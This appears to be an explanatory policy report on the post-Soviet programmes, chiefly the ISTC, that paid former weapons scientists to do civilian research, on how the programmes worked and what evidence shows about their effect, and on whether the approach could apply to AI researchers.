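# Redirecting Weapons Scientists: The Post-Soviet Programmes and Their Possible Counterpart for AI

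## Why Soviet weapons scientists became a proliferation concern

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the people who had designed and built its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost most of their income and much of their work. Western governments feared a "brain drain" in which some of these people would sell their skills, by emigrating or by working from home, to states or groups that wanted such weapons. From 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia tried to prevent this by paying weapons experts to do peaceful work, usually in their own country, a policy now known as redirection. Its main channel was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which they agreed to found that year. Redirection is the nearest precedent for a similar policy for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers.

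### A weapons complex without wages

In December 1991, CIA director Robert Gates said that the Soviet arsenal held about 27,000 nuclear weapons and that the central government in charge of them was "evaporating before our eyes" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A month later he gave the Senate figures for the workforce, which the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* presents alongside other estimates of the time. By these estimates, nearly a million former Soviet citizens worked on the production of nuclear weapons, and one or two thousand of them could design the weapons. Between 3,000 and 5,000 people had experience in producing plutonium or enriched uranium, the two materials a bomb can use. Tens or even hundreds of thousands had skills useful for building ballistic missiles.

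In Russia, the nuclear part of this complex was centred on ten cities, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. These were closed cities, fenced towns that outsiders could enter only with a permit. One of them, Chelyabinsk-70 in the Urals, dated from 1955 and was the second major Soviet centre for designing nuclear weapons, according to *Baker Focuses On Atomic Waste In Visit to Urals*, The Christian Science Monitor's report on a visit by James Baker, the US Secretary of State, in February 1992.

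The Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid* reports what Baker found. The average scientist at the laboratory earned 1,300 roubles a month and the best paid about 1,500, which was less than $15 at the tourist exchange rate. A rouble bought more in a Urals town than that rate implies, so the dollar figure makes the scientists look somewhat poorer than they were, though some had trouble feeding their families. Baker worried about how their pay compared with a foreign recruiter's offer, and the dollar figure is the right one for that comparison because a recruiter would pay in dollars. Conditions did not improve quickly. Zinberg (1995), in *The Missing Link?*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, described military institutes that went months without paying their staff while inflation eroded the value of what they did pay.

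The controls that had kept these scientists from leaving were also gone. Soviet authorities had used foreign travel to reward loyalty, and until 1987 they did not let the staff of Chelyabinsk-70 go abroad at all. A diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites Safety Refuted* said that the "system of terror" was over and that scientists who had spent their lives in closed cities could travel much more freely.

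Baker told about a hundred scientists at the laboratory that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation". But Vladislav Nikitin, the deputy director, said that nobody had left and that, as far as he knew, nobody had received an offer from abroad. He thought talk of a brain drain was itself giving people the idea of leaving. Nikitin had an interest in denying any departures, since they could have weakened the laboratory's case for aid. The risk of departures, however, strengthened that case, and his chief, Yevgeny Avrorin, asked for money that same day. Two years later, US officials acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the rush of defections had not happened, but said that many scientists had turned down offers from Iran, North Korea and Libya. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) also cites a 1998 report by two American journalists of widespread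 Iranian recruiting among veterans of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

A low count of departures was only partly reassuring. Zinberg argued that if five scientists and engineers went to work for Iran or Libya, the damage would be the same whether 100 or 100,000 had emigrated. Russian officials estimated that some 90,000 scientists left the country in 1991 alone, most of them for Israel and Germany, but that estimate does not show how many went to work for states such as Iran or Libya.

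### The Nunn-Lugar act

The American response began with alarm about nuclear warheads. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and for four days it was unclear who controlled the device for authorising a nuclear launch, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*. The coup failed, but it sped up the Soviet collapse that the plotters had wanted to prevent. In September President George Bush announced that the United States would withdraw thousands of battlefield nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and in October Gorbachev announced similar measures. Gorbachev also asked the West for help dismantling weapons.

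Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, turned that request into law. They attached an amendment to a bill about conventional forces in Europe, and in November 1991 Congress passed it as the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*. It allowed the President to move up to $400 million out of the 1992 defence budget. The resulting programme was named Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), though most people call it Nunn-Lugar. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) puts the wider package at $500 million, with the remaining $100 million for transporting humanitarian aid.

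Expertise was on the senators' minds from the start. Nunn warned of a possible spread of "scientific know-how" along with weapons and materials, in a speech that the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Congress put the word "know-how" into the act too, in its list of dangers. The part of the act that authorised spending was narrower. It limited the programme to three activities:

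- destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons;
- transporting, storing, disabling and safeguarding weapons in connection with their destruction;
- establishing verifiable safeguards against the spread of such weapons.

Nothing in that list clearly covers a physicist's salary. Congress also asked that the work use American technology and technicians as far as feasible, which suits supplying railcars and storage containers better than paying scientists in the Urals.

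Western governments had good reasons to secure the weapons before turning to the scientists. A stolen warhead is dangerous at once, whereas an expert who changes sides needs years, a laboratory and bomb material before he can produce anything. The Office of Technology Assessment describes control of the weapons as the West's first concern, and says it was partly resolved in July 1992, by which time Russia had apparently brought all the Soviet tactical weapons back to its own territory. Governments also had decades of practice in counting missiles and inspecting nuclear material, but had built virtually no multilateral equivalent for expertise, according to a paper from the Acronym Institute. There was also no channel for major financial support. American weapons laboratories had begun quiet exchange visits with their Russian counterparts, building on contacts from joint test-ban experiments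 in 1988, but Alessi and Lehman note that these visits could not provide it.

The money for scientists therefore came out of the $400 million for disarmament. In February 1992, while Baker and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, were settling plans for a science centre, an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the first US payment of $25 million would come from that sum. In October, the *FY93 National Defense Authorization Act* (1992) wrote this use into law by adding two purposes to the programme: preventing the diversion of weapons expertise to terrorist groups or third countries, and setting up science centres that would engage weapons experts in "productive, nonmilitary undertakings". It also doubled the overall ceiling to $800 million.

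### Redirection and the alternatives

The Los Angeles Times observed that Washington and Bonn could presumably have afforded to pay all the scientists, who each earned less than $15 a month. But Avrorin immediately rejected the idea of Baker simply offering them a pension, because a specialist wants interesting work as well as a living. His answer shaped redirection, which funds research meant to hold the scientists' interest as well as support their families. The Federation of American Scientists expected civilian work to prevent an immediate exodus and later to improve the Russian economy enough that fewer people would want to leave.

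Governments have dealt with other countries' weapons experts in harsher or greedier ways.

The victor can recruit the defeated side's weapons scientists. The United States did this after 1945 through Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to America. The rocket designers among them went on to build American missiles. In early 1992, some US officials considered hiring Soviet scientists to work in the West, but Secretary of State James Baker left the idea out of his speech at Chelyabinsk-70.

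An army can capture weapons scientists. The Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, followed the Allied advance through Europe to find out how far Germany had got in developing an atomic bomb, and detained leading German physicists.

A state can use travel bans and secrecy laws, backed by the threat of punishment, to keep its weapons experts from leaving. The Soviet Union relied on both until it could no longer enforce them.

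An enemy can kill a country's weapons scientists. *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025) reports that Israeli forces killed nine of Iran's leading nuclear scientists in June 2025. It also cites a count by Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark of more than 100 nuclear scientists whom governments have captured, threatened, injured or killed since 1944.

Unlike all of these, redirection leaves experts at home, free and better off than before. This makes it far easier to defend but also more fragile, because it works only while both the experts and their government cooperate.

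### Five premises

In a hypothetical case from 1992, a guidance engineer at a Russian missile institute earns $15 a month, and a state that wants ballistic missiles offers $2,000. A Western fund then offers a three-year contract, at a decent wage, for civilian navigation work at the engineer's own institute. The engineer signs and stays. The contract has prevented someone from acquiring a missile only if five conditions hold.

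1. Necessity: the weapon needs the expert. If the foreign state can work from drawings, or can buy finished missiles from somebody else, it loses nothing when the engineer stays at home. The fund has paid for some navigation research and the missile arrives on schedule. Much of the case for this premise rests on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and personal contact and can hardly pass on in writing.

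2. Scarcity: experts are few and slow to replace. The state may need a guidance engineer without needing this one. If there are thousands more, its recruiter tries the next office. Here the estimates from 1992 point in different directions for different weapons, since one or two thousand people could design a nuclear weapon while the pool of useful missile skills was perhaps a hundred times larger.

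3. Reach: the programme can find the experts. If the engineer's name is on nobody's list, the contract goes to a colleague who was never going to leave. Zinberg found that the United States and the former Soviet states were monitoring the whereabouts of only several hundred nuclear scientists, out of a group that most estimates put at 2,000 to 6,000. The margin for error is small if a handful is enough to matter: a programme that kept track of 99 in every 100 of 2,000 designers would still miss twenty.

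4. Incentive: pay and work change what experts do. The engineer might take the contract and advise the foreign state by fax in the evenings, or might have stayed anyway, out of loyalty or for the sake of a family that had lived in the same closed city for two generations. In either case the money changes nothing. Nikitin was in effect claiming the second about his own staff.

5. Consent: the experts' state and employer allow it. If the ministry refuses to let foreigners fund the institute, the engineer is left with one offer, the wrong one. Russia did agree to the ISTC, but never without misgivings. In January 1995 a leaked document from its counterintelligence service accused an American foundation that supported Russian scientists of being a cover for espionage.

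If the premise of reach, incentive or consent fails, the programme has missed its target, and better lists, projects or diplomacy might repair it. A failure of necessity or scarcity is worse, because the programme can then keep every engineer it pays and still not delay a single missile. Killing, capture and recruitment also depend on these two premises when the aim is to deny a rival the weapon, since there is little point in removing a person whom the rival does not need or can easily replace. Each of the five premises can also hold only in part. For example, a state that must settle for a second-rate engineer may still get its missile, but a worse one and later.

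Necessity and scarcity are the premises hardest to apply to AI. Frazier argues that AI experts resemble nuclear scientists in being few and of great military value, though most of them work for private companies. He counts talent as one of five inputs to AI progress, alongside compute, data, algorithms and energy. The guidance engineer's time was what economists call rival, meaning that one user's use denies it to others, so an hour spent on civilian navigation was unavailable to any missile programme. A trained AI system, however, consists of model weights, which are numbers stored in files. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (processing capacity, mostly specialised chips) can run the system, and the owner can keep using the files after someone else has copied them. Which of the five premises still hold when the expertise is stored in a file?

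## How the redirection programmes worked

The post-Soviet programmes dealt with expertise held by individual people. Their founders had to decide who counted as a weapons scientist, who could refuse a project, how money would reach the right person and what an auditor could see. The ISTC's founding documents set out these decisions in the most detail, and some of the sister programmes copied its procedures or paid scientists through it.

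### The 1992 agreement and its late start

James Baker and Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center in the Kremlin on 17 February 1992, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities signed the *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* on 27 November that year; the National Academies Press has reprinted it.

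Article II gives the centre two objectives. The first is to give weapons scientists and engineers, above all those who know about weapons of mass destruction or missiles, "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". The second is to help, through this redirection, to solve technical problems, support civilian research, advance the move to a market economy and bring former Soviet scientists into the international scientific community.

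The word "thereby" makes the second objective a by-product of the first. In practice, the second objective gave the funders another way to judge proposals, and Alessi and Lehman report that all of them came to favour projects with some hope of becoming a business. Neither objective mentions emigration or foreign recruiters. The preamble mentions reducing the incentives to spread weapons expertise, but the centre could meet its first objective by giving a civilian project to any weapons scientist, including one who had never thought of leaving.

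The negotiators expected to finish quickly, but in mid-1992 the text had to be translated into all the official languages of the European Community. By the time the translators had finished, Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict, and the parliament refused to consider the agreement or any other joint work with the West. Under Article XVIII, the agreement could enter into force only after every signatory had completed its internal procedures, which for Russia meant a parliamentary vote.

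The founding governments sent staff to Moscow anyway. Glenn Schweitzer of the US National Academy of Sciences became the first executive director, and the Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy, whose scientists had the most to gain, lent him offices at one of its institutes. His staff drafted procedures and prepared proposals before the centre legally existed.

Yeltsin broke the deadlock by force in October 1993. On 27 December the four parties signed the *Protocol on the Provisional Application of the Agreement*, reprinted by the National Research Council in 1996, which let them apply the agreement before it entered into force and so avoid the ratification vote. Provisional application began on 2 March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, and the Governing Board first met that month.

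This is why sources disagree about the founding date. China Daily's *Russia abandons $1B Western aid to weapons program* (2011) gives 1994, when the work began, while NTI gives 1992, the year of the signing. The centre describes itself as founded in 1992, but ISTC (2024) announced a thirtieth anniversary for June 2024.

The Russian parliament never ratified the agreement. Russia took part for more than twenty years under a protocol that any party could leave on six months' written notice. The agreement itself has the same notice period, so ratification would not have made leaving slower, but without it the centre lacked the parliament's support.

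### One project, step by step

The ISTC in Moscow funded projects, so the guidance engineer who earned $15 a month could not apply for a salary alone. The engineer first needed a team, a research plan and a budget.

The *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* allowed any person, institution or government to submit a proposal. Each proposal had to name the manager and participants, describe the work and its location, and divide the cost into salaries, equipment, materials, travel and overhead. An institute usually led the project. In Alessi and Lehman's example of a typical project, the nuclear weapons institute at Sarov, a closed city formerly called Arzamas-16, works with several other institutes.

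The team then had to show that enough of its members had worked on weapons. The proposal listed the scientists' specialities and experience. The list went first to a Russian government agency, then to the ISTC's staff, and then to the funding governments. For the United States, advisers from the Energy Department's laboratories worked out what percentage of the team were weapons scientists. The United States paid the full cost of a project only if weapons scientists made up most of the team. If the proportion was smaller but still significant, it would share the cost. It never required the whole team to be weapons scientists, because a bomb designer moving into an unfamiliar field needed colleagues who already knew it.

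This was largely a check on paper. The statute required the centre to guard against "the seeking or disseminating of any information of a national security nature", which could cover most of a warhead designer's career. American reviewers had met many of their Russian counterparts and could probably tell whether a claimed speciality was plausible. But the institutes supplied the names, which passed through a Russian agency, so Russian officials had considerable influence over which experts the programme reached.

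Those officials could also veto a project before the board considered it. The executive director first needed written concurrence from the government of the country where the work would take place. If that government did not answer within thirty days, the director notified the board, but silence did not count as agreement. Once Russia had agreed, it had no further vote, because Article VI leaves the approval of projects to a consensus of the board members from outside the former Soviet Union.

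The funders' review took longer. The director sent each proposal to the Scientific Advisory Committee, on which every party had members, and each member could ask up to three outside experts for an opinion. The committee's review could take up to 45 days, and the board then normally had at least 45 more to consider the proposal. The board usually met three times a year, so a badly timed proposal could wait much longer.

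The State Department ran three reviews of its own. Laboratory scientists judged the science. Officials from Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency decided whether each project suited American policy. The third review was for dual-use research, meaning civilian work that could also help someone build a weapon. Each proposal received a technical grade, a finding on its share of weapons scientists, a policy verdict and a priority rating, which was needed because the funders could not afford every proposal that passed. The United States also tried to avoid institutes it believed were doing too little to stop their knowledge from spreading.

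After approval, the centre signed a project agreement with the institute. The agreement set a schedule of work that the team had to meet to be paid. It also barred profit, capped overhead at 10% of direct costs (excluding equipment and travel) and required the institute to return unspent money. If the institute broke the terms, the centre or the funder could demand back all the money and equipment it had provided.

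The ISTC paid the engineer directly, into the engineer's own bank account. A grant paid to the institute could have gone on heating or old debts instead of wages. Direct payment also let the engineer know who was paying. However, Alessi and Lehman count health benefits, housing and the upkeep of the institutes among the costs Russia bore, so a scientist on an ISTC project normally remained an employee of a weapons institute.

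Russia also gave up its taxes on the money. Article X exempts the scientists' earnings, the institutes' receipts and any imported equipment, and the statute forbids spending project funds on taxes of any kind. A dollar therefore bought more research through the ISTC than through an ordinary contract with a Russian institute, but Russian officials came to resent the lost revenue.

The last stage was inspection. Article VIII gives the centre, and any government that funds a project, the right to examine the work on site and audit the records wherever they are. Russia and the institute had to accept this in writing before the project could start. Auditors gave at least twenty days' notice, unless the project agreement set another period. The agreement also specified which rooms, equipment, documents and people belonged to the project, and the institute could close off everything else.

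These were remarkable rights for foreigners to have inside laboratories that had recently been secret, but they covered only the funded project. An auditor could establish that the engineer had done the navigation research and been paid for it, but had no right to ask what the engineer did for the rest of the week. If the engineer was advising a foreign missile programme by fax in the evenings, an ISTC audit was unlikely to find out.

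### Grant sizes and pay

By July 1998 the ISTC had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, with 21,000 participants at nearly 300 institutes. Alessi and Lehman put the average project at roughly $320,000 over 30 months.

The $175 million comes to about $8,300 per participant, or about $280 a month over 30 months. Actual pay was lower on average, because the same money also bought equipment, materials and travel. Presumably, many participants worked on a project only part-time and pay varied widely between people. NTI reports similar figures for 2010, with grants of $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists, or an average of at most about $190 a month each.

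Dollar wages in Russia had risen a good deal by 1998, so this pay was less generous than it looks beside the $15 a month of early 1992. Alessi and Lehman, who had served on the centre's board and were asking for more money for it, describe the pay as "not extravagant" but enough to support a family. It was far below the $2,000 a month in the guidance engineer's hypothetical offer from abroad. The programme never tried to match such an offer. It assumed that most scientists preferred to stay at home and would do so if they could live decently.

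Even this modest sum was hard to keep up. The State Department took over the American funding from the Defense Department and had to find the money in a budget that also paid for embassies. By 1998 the United States had not repeated its first contribution of $25 million, and the European Union was paying substantially more. To make up the difference, the ISTC opened a Partners Program in 1997, through which companies and agencies could hire former Soviet scientists on the centre's tax-free terms. The first two dozen partners included 3M, Dow Chemical and Framatome, a French maker of nuclear reactors.

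### The sister programmes

Ukraine did not want to join a centre based in Moscow. In 1993 it agreed with the United States, Canada and Sweden to set up the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) in Kyiv. The STCU had the same purpose as the Moscow centre but was smaller, and it later funded scientists in several other former Soviet states. The United States initially set aside $10 million for it.

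The US Department of Energy wanted scientists to have work that would outlast the grants. In 1994 it began the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired institutes in the former Soviet Union with the department's laboratories. If the technology looked saleable, an American company joined the project and shared the cost. The department and its Sandia laboratory also became ISTC partners so they could send money to Russian scientists without losing part of it to tax.

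The department's Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to bring civilian jobs to whole towns. Russia had more nuclear weapons workers than it needed, and nearly all of them lived in the ten closed cities, where the weapons institutes and factories were almost the only large employers. The initiative paid for business training, office space and communications, and tried to attract companies, so that workers could find civilian jobs without moving away. It began in three cities, including the former Chelyabinsk-70. The agreement behind it expired in 2003 because the American and Russian governments could not agree on who would be liable for accidents and other damage. Two years later, the ISTC held a workshop with representatives of the closed cities to see what it could do there instead.

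Biological and chemical weapons experts joined the programmes later. The ISTC began with nuclear scientists, who were still the majority of its participants in 1998, though by then its funders were under pressure to spend more on biological and chemical experts. The State Department paid for much of this work through the centre, and other American agencies supplied research partners. The Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme funded joint research and better security for collections of dangerous microbes. A microbiologist can produce a weapon with far less than the large state enterprise a warhead designer needs. American officials therefore valued these grants partly because they brought foreign scientists inside institutes that no treaty allowed anyone to inspect, although the Russian Defence Ministry's own biological laboratories stayed closed to those scientists.

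| Programme | Who paid | Who was paid | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC (Moscow, from 1994) | United States, European Union, Japan, later others; Russia gave offices and tax relief | Project teams at former Soviet institutes, through personal bank accounts | Weapons scientists on civilian projects; later, projects that could support themselves |
| STCU (Kyiv) | United States, Canada and Sweden at first; later the European Union | Teams in Ukraine and several other former Soviet states | As for the ISTC |
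| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (from 1994) | US Department of Energy, with companies sharing some costs | American laboratories and former Soviet institutes | Products, businesses and lasting civilian jobs |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative (1998–2003) | US Department of Energy | Businesses, training and civilian facilities in closed cities | New jobs and a smaller weapons workforce |
| Biological and chemical programmes | US State and Defense Departments and other agencies | Former weapons institutes and their staff, often through the ISTC | Civilian research, access to the institutes, safer collections |

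The programmes are hard to compare because they defined success differently, as the last column shows. The ISTC could report a success on the day a project began, even if the scientist was still employed by a weapons institute. The Nuclear Cities Initiative succeeded only when someone had a new job and the old one no longer existed. That standard was much harder to meet, and it depended on investors being willing to open a business in a closed city in the Urals.

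### What the participation totals count

The figure most often quoted for the ISTC is about 58,000 weapons scientists and team members. Teams included people who had never worked on weapons, and a project with only a bare majority of weapons scientists could qualify for full American funding. Accounts of the centre can overlook this distinction. China Daily, for example, wrote that it had given "tens of thousands of experts in nuclear, chemical and biological warfare" the chance to do civilian research.

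The total also counts everyone who took part at any time since 1994, however briefly, so it does not show how many people the centre was supporting in a given year. In 2010 that number was a little over 11,000. Adding together the totals of different programmes would count some people more than once, because the same physicist at Sarov could work on an ISTC project one year and an Energy Department project the next.

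More recent totals are larger. In August 2025 the Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025) put them at 76,000 scientists and more than 4,500 projects. Two months later Karina Angelieva, the centre's executive director, gave totals of 85,000 scientists, more than 4,700 projects and about $1.5 billion in a presentation, *Kazakhstan* (2025). The centre is unlikely to have recruited 9,000 scientists in two months, so the two counts must use different rules or dates. Both refer to scientists without specifying weapons scientists, and the centre now works in about a hundred countries, most of which never had a Soviet weapons institute.

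The funding figures have a similar problem. The ISTC reported that it had put more than $850 million directly into projects by 2010, and it awarded $25.5 million in grants that year. Reaching $1.5 billion by 2025 would have required more than $40 million a year, even though Russia, which had 342 of the 448 continuing projects in 2010, left during that period. The $1.5 billion probably includes more than grants to scientists.

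The most useful number for judging how well the programme prevented proliferation would be the share of dangerous experts it reached. Zinberg put the number of nuclear scientists with critical knowledge at 2,000 to 6,000. The ISTC had several times as many participants in 1998, 21,000, but it could have reached nearly all of these scientists or missed many of them while paying their less dangerous colleagues.

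### How Russia withdrew its consent

Alessi and Lehman thought the ISTC had escaped the anti-Western mood of the 1990s because it was international, kept a low profile and treated Russia as an equal. That protection lasted about another decade. By 2006, according to Schweitzer (2012), Russian government spokesmen had begun to say that the redirection of weapons scientists was complete. On 11 August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the centre.

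The decree gave no explanation, but WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* lists several reasons for it. Russian security agencies feared military and commercial espionage, a suspicion that had also appeared in the leaked counterintelligence document of 1995. Officials disliked the centre's tax-free status and argued that the centre had done its job, since most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and the state was again paying for science. The Moscow Times (2011) adds that the Kremlin was closing foreign aid programmes in general because it no longer wanted to be treated as a charity case.

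The argument that the programmes had done their job has some merit. They were meant for an emergency in which weapons scientists could not live on a state salary, and by 2010 that emergency had largely passed in Russia. But the argument also suited a Russian government that wanted foreigners out of its laboratories, and Russia's decision did not depend on whether its partners accepted the argument.

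Russia agreed to let its institutes finish their projects before it left the centre, which early reports had wrongly said would close within six months. The ISTC's *Statement of the 53rd Governing Board*, from June 2011, says that Russia would give formal notice once the projects were complete and leave six months later, in 2015. At the same meeting the board approved two new projects, in Belarus and Kazakhstan, worth a total of $494,880, compared with 31 projects worth $3.9 million in December 2006.

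Much of the remaining time went on arguments about property. The ISTC still legally owned the equipment in Russian institutes, and handing it over could have incurred tax. The board refused to spend any of its money on Russian taxes, and at the end of 2012 it was still urging Russia to find a general solution. There were also unpaid loans, the archives and the cost of the headquarters building to settle. The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015, according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, and its papers on Russia went to two Russian archives.

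Most other American threat reduction work in Russia ended in the same years. The umbrella agreement for Cooperative Threat Reduction expired in June 2013, and the two governments replaced it with a narrower one. In December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations, Russia told the United States it would end most joint work on securing nuclear material in Russia. Every project since 1994 had required the host government's consent, and once Moscow withheld it, the funders could no longer reach Russian weapons scientists on the old terms.

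### The two centres since 2015

The ISTC moved to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, where it had a branch office in the country to build on. Canada had already given notice in 2013. In December 2015 the remaining parties signed a new agreement to continue the centre, with Kazakhstan as host. The European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Proposal for a Council Decision* (2015) names ten parties to it:

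- the European Union together with Euratom, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Norway;
- Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

Representatives of the same ten attended the centre's 79th Governing Board meeting, which the ISTC held on 26 November, apparently in 2024.

The ISTC's budget is harder to establish. In December 2025 the centre announced that its board had approved an operating budget for 2026, but did not give the amount. Its projects give some idea of the scale. It had 49 under way in December 2023, down from 448 in 2010, and at the 79th meeting Japan offered $700,000 for two more.

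The centre's mission has changed more than its membership. Angelieva's presentation describes the mission as peaceful scientific collaboration for "a safer, more secure, and sustainable world", with priorities that include biosafety, nuclear safety, earthquake monitoring, health threats and AI. Of the three projects that Japan funded in December 2025, one is on how wild cereals respond to radiation and two are on ways of making hydrogen. The board still lists preventing weapons proliferation among the centre's purposes, but the centre now pursues this largely through training and safety work. Most of the Soviet weapons scientists for whom it was founded have reached the end of their careers.

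The STCU lost its largest founding partner, the United States, in 2026. On 7 January President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering American agencies to leave 66 international bodies, including the STCU, as soon as possible. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 2026) describes membership of all 66 as contrary to American interests and gives no separate reason for any of them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a statement that some of the institutions were pursuing agendas contrary to those interests (Sobhan, 2026, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations*).

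The ISTC is not on the list, although it grew out of the same policy and its members discussed how to support the Kyiv centre as recently as 2023. The United States still appears to be a member. According to the ISTC's news for autumn 2026, the United States and Kazakhstan opened a classroom with a reactor simulator in Almaty, which suggests that the two countries were still working together in the centre's field but does not prove membership. Trump wrote in the January memorandum that he was still reviewing further findings from the Secretary of State, so he may add more organisations to the list.

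## Whether redirection reduced proliferation

A redirection grant succeeds when it keeps a scientist out of a foreign weapons programme they would otherwise have joined, which nobody can observe directly. A sale that never took place leaves no contract or airline ticket, and a physicist who turned down an Iranian offer in 1995 had little reason to tell an auditor. Investigators can count only the leaks they learn of, and that count is low. Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, inferred that the US Department of Energy's grants had apparently worked, since hostile countries had obtained relatively little nuclear know-how traceable directly to Russia.

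Nobody knows how many scientists would have left if there had been no grants, so the number who did leave doesn't show whether the programmes worked. Suppose five left. The programmes might have stopped forty-five others or none, and the record would look the same. Russian scientists also had other reasons to stay, including families in the closed cities, a security service that still watched them and, from the late 1990s, a growing economy.

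Comparing funded scientists with unfunded ones does not by itself show whether the grants reduced proliferation, because the grants were not awarded at random. Institutes picked the teams, and reviewers picked the best proposals. A physicist with a strong record, good English and friends at an American laboratory was more likely to win a grant, and probably less likely to need a job in Iran even without one. There have been two serious attempts to go beyond this comparison. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber asked scientists what they would do. Ina Ganguli studied a set of grants for which the cutoff between winners and losers was nearly arbitrary.

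### A survey of 602 scientists

Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in 2002 and 2003. The respondents worked at twenty institutes across Russia. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which Ball gave as a lecture in December 2004, describes the survey as the first, to her knowledge, to compare participants in American nonproliferation programmes systematically with non-participants.

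The central question was whether respondents would consider moving to a state such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their own field. About 21% said they would. The share was 25% among those without a Western grant and 12% among grant recipients. (Two groups of equal size would average 18 or 19%, so the overall figure must rest on a slightly different count.) With about 300 people in each group, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap, though it becomes a more plausible explanation if respondents from the same institute tended to answer alike, as they may have. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go.

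Russian grants made no such difference, according to the conference version of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the incentive premise, that a scientist with enough money will stay put. Western grants may have worked better because they were larger, or because they gave scientists foreign colleagues and some hope of further funding. Either explanation would support redirection. But Western funders may also have picked people who were never going to leave, in which case their grants changed nothing.

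Comparing the recipients with unsuccessful applicants, who had also wanted Western money, would best test that last possibility. But there were only about 72 unsuccessful applicants, and Ball's 25% figure combines them with scientists who had never applied. The recipients' answers may also have been too reassuring, since scientists who lived partly on Western grants had a reason to hide an interest in Iran from Western researchers.

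The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme to evaluate its own support for Russian science. Livermore, Ball's employer, ran projects under the Energy Department's programme. Both main results, that the danger was real and that grants reduced it, suited an agency that wanted to keep spending, and Ball recommended that it continue. This does not show that the numbers are biased, but it is a good reason to want a second survey by somebody else.

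The sample also missed the people who mattered most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so Ball and Gerber surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could relate to weapons. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) describes the respondents as scientists with knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, but this is too generous because the sample excluded the ministry's own weapons designers. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go to rogue states than the rest, so the results may apply to warhead designers too, although designers in the closed cities lived under tighter controls. The survey also could not include anyone who had already left Russia.

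Saying that one would consider a move is also very different from making one. The question was about working in one's own field, which might not involve weapons. Most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad, and most felt responsible for how others used their research. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a second paper from the same survey, reports that such norms were common but weaker among younger scientists. On the other hand, a chemist who was negotiating with a foreign government is unlikely to have admitted it to a sociologist. The true share of potential defectors could therefore be well above or well below 21%.

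If the grants did cut willingness from 25% to 12%, the number of experts open to an offer would fall from 250 to 120 in every 1,000. A state that needed five of them, the number in Zinberg's warning about Iran and Libya, could still fill every post, but it would have to approach about twice as many people, with a greater risk that one of them would report it. The effect would matter more to a state that needed a whole design team, or a speciality that only a few Russians had.

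### The Soros emergency grants

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) studied what scientists did after receiving money, rather than what they said they would do. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union and created the International Science Foundation to distribute it. In 1993 the foundation gave $500 in cash, roughly a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 basic researchers.

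Soros wanted the money out quickly, and only four months passed between the announcement and the payments. That left no time for peer review, so the foundation gave grants to anyone who met fixed criteria. Applicants needed at least three papers in qualifying journals between 1988 and 1993. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 on research, and that they had not worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 or earned more than $1,000 that year. Nobody checked afterwards whether they kept to their research.

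The rule made a fair comparison possible. Two physicists of about the same age in the same city might each have published two papers in 1992. One also had a paper from 1988 and so qualified with three, while the other's earlier paper was from 1987, a year too old to count, so she missed the grant. They should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the money. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

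Many eligible scientists never applied, and some people just below the line appear in the data as recipients, partly because of errors in matching names. Crossing the line therefore raised the share of scientists with a grant by only 15 percentage points. Scientists just above the line published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997 than those just below it. If the grants caused the whole difference, scientists who owed their grant to crossing the line each published about 2.7 more papers because of it (0.4 divided by 0.15).

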